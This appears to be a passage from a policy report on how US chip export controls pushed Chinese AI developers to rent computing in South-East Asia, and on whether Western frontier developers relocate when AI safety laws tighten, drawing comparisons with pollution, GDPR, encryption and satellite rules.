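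These estimates are uncertain because data centre operators rarely name their tenants and smugglers hide their sales. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gave a range for rented computing whose upper end is about twice the Institute's figure for all of China's computing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in late November, lowered the newsletter's earlier estimate of the rented share.

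| Estimate | Rented computing, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Over 900,000, calculated from the share | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not comparable |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2026 | About 1 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31% |

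The Institute and ChinaTalk nearly agree on how much computing Chinese companies rent, but they differ more on the total. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, whereas ChinaTalk's April estimate was 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The fall in the rented share from a third to a fifth therefore comes largely from a higher count of the computing inside China, and is not evidence that companies rented less.

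The rented chips matter more for frontier AI than their share of the total suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates, using numbers it calls illustrative, that they provide a third of the computing power Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models.

Much of this computing is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Using Epoch AI's data on large sites, ChinaTalk found that 94 per cent of the overseas computing at sites linked to Chinese tenants was in three Johor data centres. Capacity at likely Chinese-tenanted sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk inferred who some of the tenants were, so not all of these links are confirmed.

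### ByteDance in Malaysia and Moonshot in Thailand

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears to be one of the largest renters. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that it was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware that Aolani reportedly owned before the deal. In H100-equivalents the chips amount to:

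36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 82,000

That is more than 100 times the threshold in the November rule, so Aolani would need a licence to continue unless the chips are used only for recommender systems.

That exemption could matter for ByteDance, whose main product is a feed of recommended videos. DayOne, which runs two of the three large Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company it describes only as having a "leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance. The revenue figure does not show how much of the computing is used to recommend videos and how much is used to train language models.

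Besides the alleged distillation, the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that the White House had identified the machines as GB300 servers, which contain Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Moonshot has said K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

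Some evidence supports the claim about chips. According to Business Standard, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reported in November that recent models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group showed signs of training on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, but his finding does not show which they did or whether any of the chips were in Thailand. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas computing would lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. This suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on computing outside China.

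Calling the chips in Thailand "banned" is loaded, because whether Moonshot could lawfully rent them there is part of the dispute over rentals before November 2026.

### What did subsidiaries buy?

The claim that Chinese subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips abroad is weakly supported. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) attributes the figure to one unnamed source quoted by the South China Morning Post, and Reuters attributes it to one unnamed industry source, who may be the same person. The Tom's Hardware article also gives the figure as chips in its headline but as servers in its text, which is a large difference because many AI servers hold eight chips.

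ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for licences covering 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that the House disclosed on 19 November. BIS returned the applications without approving or refusing them. ChinaTalk estimates that approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies had abroad. The applications suggest that these two companies thought they needed permission. Smaller or less cautious companies may still have bought chips, including from server makers, without asking for it.

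Tom's Hardware reports that shipments of AI chips to Malaysia rose by 366 per cent when officials began to act against smuggling in 2025. It suggests that purchases by Chinese subsidiaries could explain the rise. But Microsoft, Google and other American companies were also building in Malaysia, and Malaysian import records do not show which company the chips serve.

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is weak evidence of where the chips went, because Nvidia reported that revenue by the customer's billing address. Fedasiuk points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. But Nvidia said that less than 2 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 came from goods shipped to Singapore, because customers used the city to centralise their invoices.

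### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and faces two different allegations. The Jakarta Post's *Rewriting ASEAN's AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026) says that American authorities have investigated whether chips went to China, which would have broken the export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes an investigation into the supply of American computing power to Chinese customers. If the chips stayed in South-East Asia, that supply may have been lawful before November 2026.

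American officials have so far confirmed a criminal investigation, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on the Entity List. A listing requires reasonable cause to believe that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, not proof of a crime. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign that Megaspeed was diverting its products. ChinaTalk goes further than the confirmed facts when it treats the case as clear evidence that Chinese companies get computing through innocent-looking intermediaries.

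The Institute for Progress's 22 per cent share for all smuggling amounts to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025 is consistent with that. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of Epoch's figure, and Epoch inferred the rest from the likelihood that much smuggling goes undetected.

The largest prosecution on the House committee's list began in March 2026, when a grand jury indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates over $2.5 billion of servers. In another case, over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, one defendant had pleaded guilty. Most of the other cases had not gone beyond charges when the committee published the list in April.

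### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research. Its developer, founded in China as Butterfly Effect, built it on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and launched it in March 2025. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company that spring. The US Treasury then reportedly asked whether the deal fell under its restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI.

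By July 2025 Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Of its roughly 120 employees in China, it transferred about 40 core technical staff to Singapore and dismissed most of the rest. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus, for more than $2 billion according to press reports. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

Beijing still treated the company as under its jurisdiction. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the acquisition complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. In March, news organisations reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

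China based its claim on the technology, which Chinese engineers had developed in China. It had no territorial claim over a Singapore company or its American buyer, but it had practical power because the founders were in China. The United States also bases its claim over chips on their origin.

Access to American investors, customers and models explains Manus's move better than the chip controls do. The company did not train frontier models and had little need for large clusters, but it relied on Claude, which Anthropic does not supply to Chinese-owned companies. The case is evidence that investment rules and suppliers' policies can lead a company that builds applications to relocate. The main Chinese developers of frontier models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, still have their headquarters in China.

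The American headquarters test would no longer cover such a developer if neither it nor its ultimate parent remained in China, although the new ownership checks could reveal the restructuring.

### China's limits on departures

Beijing could already stop such moves before Manus. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added some AI technologies to the catalogue, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in a sale.

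Beijing's limits on people are less formal. According to press reports in early 2025, Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. An export-control proposal from October 2026 would add to Beijing's limits on AI technology leaving China.

These limits make moving a company abroad riskier than renting a data centre there. A founder who emigrates may lose the right to travel or to sell the business, whereas an engineer in Hangzhou can train a model in a Johor data centre while the expertise and the company stay in China. Beijing's policy and Washington's old position on cloud services therefore both pushed developers towards renting computing abroad.

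This means allied governments cannot count on Chinese laboratories moving to places where allied safety laws would bind them more directly. It also means a rule on chips abroad can affect a laboratory's computing while its researchers and plans stay under Chinese control.

### What did the controls cause?

The dates of the rules and the moves fit the view that the controls caused much of the change.

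| Date | Change in American rules | What Chinese companies did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips for China | Rented more computing in South-East Asia |
| April 2025 | Limits on the H20, the Nvidia chip made for China | Alibaba and ByteDance moved more training abroad |
| May 2025 | BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | May have bought chips through subsidiaries |
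| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large rentals | Planned to move part of their 2027 spending to Chinese chips |

The best evidence is for the move offshore that followed the H20 limits of April 2025. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a Financial Times report that the two companies had steadily shifted training to places such as Singapore and Malaysia since then. A data centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware and obey the rules. A few months later, Omdia's *China hyperscalers commercialize AI amid export restrictions but modern GPUs remain limited* (2025) also reported significant interest in moving Chinese workloads abroad to get access to modern chips, and possibly more training data.

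DeepSeek, by comparison, had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the later bans, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times said it kept training in China. If other companies had moved training abroad mainly for foreign customers or cheap land, DeepSeek would have had similar reasons to leave. DeepSeek is only one company, though, and an American official has since said that it also obtained Blackwell chips that the controls barred from China.

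The kind of computing that moved abroad also suggests that the controls prompted the move. The House committee reports that Chinese companies used foreign data centres to train their most advanced models and left much of the simpler work of answering users to domestic chips. Demand from foreign customers would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because users get answers faster from nearby computers, while training can take place almost anywhere.

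Other causes explain more of the construction boom than the controls do. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, which pushed developers across the border into Johor. DayOne began as the international arm of the Chinese data centre company GDS, which announced its first Johor campus in 2021, a year before the first broad chip controls. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, put the South-East Asian market for computing centres at $8.7 billion in 2025. It listed data localisation policies, which require companies to keep data inside a country, first among the causes of the market's growth. The institute has a reason to play down sanctions, but American companies were also expanding in the region.

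Caixin's *AI Computing Boom Drives Data Center Expansion Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) attributes the expansion to both demand for AI and spillover from the rivalry between the United States and China. It adds that companies want computing close to their users. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and some of that capacity will serve local customers.

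Chinese companies are more likely to go to Malaysia for chips than for cheap power. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) calculate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, compared with about 15 gigawatts in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* lists land and electricity among South-east Asia's attractions for both American and Chinese companies, but electricity is a better reason to build in Malaysia for American companies that are short of power at home.

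So the controls probably caused most of the shift in frontier training, and a smaller part of the growth in data centres around it.

### Why 24 per cent is not the leakage rate

The Institute's 24 per cent compares rented computing with all of China's computing. Leakage through rentals compares different quantities:

rental leakage = rented chips that the controls caused ÷ chips that the controls kept out of China

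Nobody can directly observe how much renting the controls caused or how much computing they kept out of China. Suppose Chinese companies rent 1.1 million H100-equivalents and would have rented 200,000 of them anyway for customers abroad, so the controls caused the other 900,000. Rental leakage, the rentals caused by the controls as a share of the computing they kept out, is 30 per cent if the controls kept out 3 million H100-equivalents and 10 per cent if they kept out 9 million. If China's computing totals 4.6 million H100-equivalents, the rented share is 24 per cent in both cases.

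Total leakage would also include any Chinese-made chips that exist because of the controls.

### Building on Chinese chips

China's move to domestic chips began long before the November 2026 rule. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese chip designers were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated, citing geopolitics and China's wish for self-reliance as causes. The same month, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) described a draft government plan for a network that would use 80 per cent domestic chips by 2028. Such a policy makes it hard to isolate the effect of American controls.

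The November rule seems to have sped up the shift. Reuters reported in early December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would move part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rentals to domestic alternatives, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia's products and was considering moving up to half. Alibaba was turning to its own chip unit, and ByteDance to its own designs as well as Huawei's and Cambricon's. None had settled the amounts, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

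Chinese developers can shift their spending to Huawei chips more easily than they can replace the computing power they would have bought from Nvidia. The House committee's report puts the cost of computing on Huawei's Ascend 910C at nearly three times that of Nvidia's B30A, a chip proposed for the Chinese market. At that ratio, the 15 billion yuan that Tencent might redirect would buy a little over a third as much computing from Huawei as from Nvidia. Newer Huawei chips may narrow the difference.

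Supply is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100 and that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States.

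Progress on software may be quicker. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, along with two hours of performance data from its live service. This shows that Huawei's chips can run a model for users at scale. Training a frontier model on them is harder, and DeepSeek's next model, planned for 2027, will be the test. Huawei has also brought forward a training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027.

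Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement of the controls on rentals and smuggling, combined with an end to H200 sales, to widen the American lead over China in computing from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030, the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew strongly. The controls could therefore have a large effect for a few years and a much smaller one afterwards.

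### The first weeks after the November rule

Suppliers and landlords reacted first. In early November, before the rule appeared, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concerns. After the rule appeared, Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while they worked out how to comply. The day after the rule took effect, the Emirati company DAMAC, which had reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing, withdrew from a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

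These are signs of a pause in new capacity. Chinese companies may still have the computing they already rent, because existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* quotes an analyst who expects slower investment in Malaysia and Thailand into 2027 but thinks local demand will sustain the wider market. If she is right, the size of the slowdown will be a better measure of how much the boom depended on Chinese tenants.

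Reports of delayed models need similar caution. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was expected to release GLM-5.5 in November and was running late. One of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule was only a week old when Reuters reported the delay, so it is very unlikely to have caused all of it. Kyle Chan told Lin that American companies' efforts to stop distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the loss of rented chips would mainly affect the large training runs for new ones.

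Chinese developers could also move their rentals next to the United States, where the rule does not apply. The Carnegie Endowment judged in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance probably avoided American data centres, but at the time they had an easy alternative in Malaysia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the legal status of data centres inside the United States, which may discourage Chinese companies from signing long leases there.

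The rule's eventual effect depends heavily on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping about half would delay it by around six months. BIS had only eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. It wants 65 by the end of 2027, if Congress provides the money.

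## Do developers in allied states leave when rules tighten?

Chinese developers responded to American controls by moving computing abroad but kept their headquarters and staff in China. Developers in allied states have moved even less in response to AI safety laws. OpenAI has warned that it might leave a jurisdiction, or discussed leaving one, at least three times since 2023, but it has not left any. No frontier developer has announced that it is moving its headquarters to another country to escape such a law. Companies have delayed products in Europe and built data centres abroad, but mostly for reasons other than safety laws.

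### Threats to leave and what followed

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the draft would over-regulate and that the company would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. The Decoder (2023) thought OpenAI had never intended to leave Google a market of more than 500 million customers. OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich and signed the EU's code of practice.

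Altman may not have been bluffing. He had said OpenAI would leave only if it could not comply, and he expected legislators to soften the draft. They changed the rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under the draft he criticised.

The forecasts about California's SB 1047 also went untested, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's claim that companies would leave the state if the bill passed. In its letter, OpenAI made a looser prediction, that "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" would leave, which could happen without any existing company moving. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that companies would gain nothing by moving, because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. Newsom wrote in his veto message (Governor of California, 2024)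 that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That concentration meant California had a lot to lose, but it also suggests that companies have strong reasons to be there.

In 2025 OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed its conversion to a for-profit structure, with $19 billion of funding at stake. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. That October the state's attorney general let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI made several commitments, including one to stay in California. The dispute concerned charity law, not AI safety, but it suggests that the possibility of leaving can be useful to a company in a negotiation even if it stays.

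One frontier developer, xAI, now has a parent company in Texas because SpaceX bought it in 2026. SpaceX had earlier moved its headquarters there from California. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, said he moved SpaceX because of a California law about schools and gender identity, and he had publicly supported SB 1047.

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the largest developers have stayed in California and asked for changes to the law. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom against a patchwork of state rules. A year later, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's report that the law's disclosure rules had not covered the Hugging Face break-in. A company preparing to leave is unlikely to ask for wider duties, but it might do so to head off stricter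 ones. OpenAI wanted the new duty to cover only conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, still listed its principal executive offices in San Francisco.

The record is short, and SB 53 requires little of companies this rich. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener himself said in February that it was too soon to judge the law. Stricter rules may follow. In November a panel Newsom had appointed recommended emergency shutdown orders, state-licensed auditors and a power to limit the use of AI to design AI. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts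 an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on the proposals with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A limit on research would burden a laboratory far more than publishing a safety framework does, so the reaction to SB 53 is a poor guide to how companies would respond to one.

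### More staff in London

Anthropic and OpenAI each employed about 200 people in London in April 2026. Anthropic then announced an office for 800 people, and OpenAI announced one for more than 500, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*. Both companies described the new offices as expansion, and neither announced a transfer of its American research staff.

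After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, London's mayor wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposing the city as a more significant base, as City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reports. British officials also suggested listing the company's shares in both Britain and the United States. Anthropic took office space in Britain but kept its headquarters in San Francisco and listed in New York. Even a full move would have been weak evidence about whether safety laws make developers leave, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was not about those laws.

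An office in London also gives an American company little protection from the US government. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption from the June export order on Anthropic's models and that the answer was "zero chance".

### Late launches in Europe

Delayed products are much easier to find than relocated companies. These are five well-known cases from before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

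| Product | US launch | EU launch | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | No detailed public explanation |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Partly a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
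| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Withheld | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | No detailed public explanation |

Where the companies gave a reason, it was mostly data protection. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's wider count, 11 per cent of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. This also suggests that data protection was the main reason, because Britain kept the EU's data-protection rules but has no AI Act. If Britain is a fair comparison, the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws together account for only about four of the EU's 11 percentage points.

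A late launch delays European users' access by some months, but the developer still builds the model in the same place. The delay may even mean that EU officials know less about the model.

### Why American laboratories build data centres abroad

American AI laboratories have moved computing abroad more than any other part of their operations. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The agreement grew out of President Trump's tour of the Gulf, and the Emirates promised matching investment in American infrastructure. Two months later OpenAI announced a site in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap. xAI plans to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

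Power, capital and diplomacy explain these projects well, but a wish to escape safety law does not, because California's SB 53 counts the computing operations used to train a model wherever the chips are. If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, it would still be a frontier developer under that law, and the chips would still need an American export licence.

Regulation of data centres has become a reason to build abroad. Anthropic told investors that most of its data centres were in the United States, which exposed it to regulatory changes, moratoriums on construction and power failures. It was expanding abroad to reduce those risks, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. Oracle had already declared that events beyond its control were disrupting a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI, after environmental groups and regulatory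 setbacks complicated the campus's power supply, Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*.

These restrictions may grow. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45 per cent of planned American data centres. Several candidates who had campaigned for moratoriums won in the November elections. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data-centre investment in Malaysia the next day, but it must have planned the project well before the vote. One executive quoted in the article calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus", although he and most of the other executives quoted sell related services and have an interest in how customers see it.

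Another source expects training to move abroad more readily than the work of answering American users' requests, which needs nearby servers. Rules about electricity and water could therefore push frontier training out of the country sooner than the safety laws would. Building overseas also exposes companies to new risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target such sites to harm their rivals.

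### Did pollution rules move factories?

Economists have studied relocation longest in manufacturing. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of research on environmental rules, found that stricter rules can reduce trade, employment and investment in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But the effects were small compared with those of market conditions and the quality of the local workforce.

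Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied how pollution rules affected trade in 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, regulatory costs explained about a tenth of the growth in trade. Hanna (2010) compared American multinationals with more and less exposure to the Clean Air Act over three decades. The Act led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent, but most of their production did not move.

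Firms seem to move more easily within a country than between countries. Greenstone (2002) compared US counties that met federal air-quality standards with counties that failed them and so faced stricter rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the figure probably overstates the national loss.

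Pollution control most resembles frontier AI regulation in its cost. Like a duty to publish a safety framework, it usually takes a small share of revenue. Greenstone's result is a warning for California in particular, because a laboratory can open an office in Texas without changing its currency, visas or export status. Pollution research may understate how mobile AI is, since a factory owner has to abandon equipment to move, while a developer that rents computing can put its next training run in another state.

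### Apps and start-ups after Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, resembles the AI Act more closely because it binds foreign companies that serve Europeans. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law and found that the entry of new apps fell by half. Their evidence depends mainly on changes over time, so other changes at the store could explain some of the fall. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users.

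Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared changes in venture funding in Europe and the United States over the same months. The number of deals for European technology companies fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 per cent. The study ends a few months after the law took effect, and investors may have been waiting to see how officials would enforce it.

The companies in these studies gave up a product or struggled to raise money more often than they moved. Moving from Berlin to Boston does not free a company from the GDPR or the AI Act while it has German users. The two laws differ mainly in cost. Legal fees can exceed everything a small app earns, whereas the AI Act's heavier duties fall on developers that spend enormous sums on training. The app results are therefore a better guide to how small companies that modify models would respond than to how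 OpenAI would.

### Encryption and satellites

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. American companies could generally sell mass-market software abroad only with 40-bit keys, while customers at home could have 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a foreign customer's key was 2^88 times easier to find by trying every possibility.

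Foreign companies met the demand. Hoffman and colleagues (1999), at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Demand was growing everywhere, so this count cannot show how many of those products resulted from the controls. But some American companies clearly worked around the rules. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a Californian encryption firm, set up a subsidiary in Australia to sell strong encryption written by Australian programmers, without needing to move its headquarters. Washington relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

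Encryption software was easy to develop abroad because it took only skilled people and ordinary computers. Research ideas and finished model weights move just as easily, but training a frontier model takes scarce chips and a large power supply. Most of those chips remain under American jurisdiction wherever a laboratory moves.

Satellites are closer to AI in their dependence on specialised hardware. American makers lost market share after the 1999 switch to arms-export rules, although published figures for the loss differ. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, put the American share of manufacturing revenue at about 63 per cent in the late 1990s and 42 per cent between 2002 and 2006. An article in The Space Review reported a fall from 83 to 50 per cent.

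How much of this the rules caused is disputed. The telecommunications crash of 2001 cut orders for new satellites, European makers were already improving, and a weak euro made their products cheaper until about 2002. In a survey that the US Air Force and Commerce Department published in 2007, space companies blamed export controls for nearly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. The figure comes from companies that wanted the rules relaxed, but it is at least an estimate of the controls' effect alone.

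American satellite makers lost business without moving abroad, because their customers could buy from Europe. American AI developers could lose customers in a similar way if they had to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that they would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese laboratories. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. European satellite makers did not depend on the American industry in that way.

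### When does a move pay?

| Case | Cost of the rule relative to revenue | Mobility of staff and capital | Dependence on scarce inputs | Could a company escape by operating elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution rules | Usually small | Low for existing factories | Moderate | Yes |
| GDPR | High for small apps, low for large companies | High | Low | Not while it served Europeans |
| Encryption controls | High for sellers of security software | High | Low | Yes, if foreigners wrote the code independently |
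| Satellite controls | High for foreign sales | Low, but customers could switch | High | Yes, if the maker avoided American parts |
| Frontier AI rules | Low for disclosure, high for a pause | High for staff and rented computing | High | Depends on the rule's legal basis |

A company's decision can be written as a simple comparison:

gain from moving = (cost of the rule × share of that cost the move avoids) − cost of moving

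The first term varies enormously between AI rules. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before. The maximum SB 53 fine of $1 million is about 0.006 per cent of that. A rule that held the company's growth back by three months would have cost it, in that quarter alone:

16.8 − (16.8 ÷ 1.45) ≈ $5.2 billion

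This estimate assumes that all the growth depended on work the rule would have delayed, so the true cost would probably be lower. Even a tenth of the estimate is more than 500 times the maximum fine. Laboratories that tolerate disclosure duties might still move to avoid a pause.

The share of its duties that a developer can avoid by moving depends on the rule's legal basis. Under a market-access rule, that share is close to zero, because a developer that moves from Paris to Abu Dhabi has the same duties as long as it sells in Paris. The rule also binds foreign competitors that sell there, so a developer that stays is not at a disadvantage in that market.

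Requiring a licence to train within one state's territory has the opposite effect. Suppose California required permission for every training run above 10^26 operations inside the state, and the process took three months. A developer could rent chips in Texas, train there without waiting, and send the finished weights back to San Francisco in a few hours, without relocating its researchers. The developer would avoid nearly all of the rule's burden, and California would lose oversight of the training without preventing it. The state could remove much of the incentive to train elsewhere by also requiring the licence for models sold to Californians.

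A national licence would be harder to escape. Anthropic depends on TSMC's chips and on computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and thezvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Those contracts tie it to suppliers more than to any one country, since the large cloud companies operate in many. But the United States, unlike California, could refuse to license chip exports to a foreign data centre that offered a way round its training rules.

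When a developer moves its headquarters abroad, American tax law generally still treats it as American if its former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new foreign parent.

### Companies that never start

Records of departures leave out companies that were never started because a new law deterred their would-be founders. The app study could detect this effect because thousands of apps normally appear each month. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world, so if a law prevented one new company every few years, no statistical test would reliably find it. SB 53's revenue threshold should limit the effect, because it exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties. The stricter European law did not deter at least one prominent founder, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who based his new company in Paris.

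The record is also biased because it covers only the rules that were enacted. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul softened the RAISE Act, and EU negotiators revised the AI Act under pressure from industry. Policymakers may have dropped the provisions that would have driven companies away, leaving only those that companies could accept.

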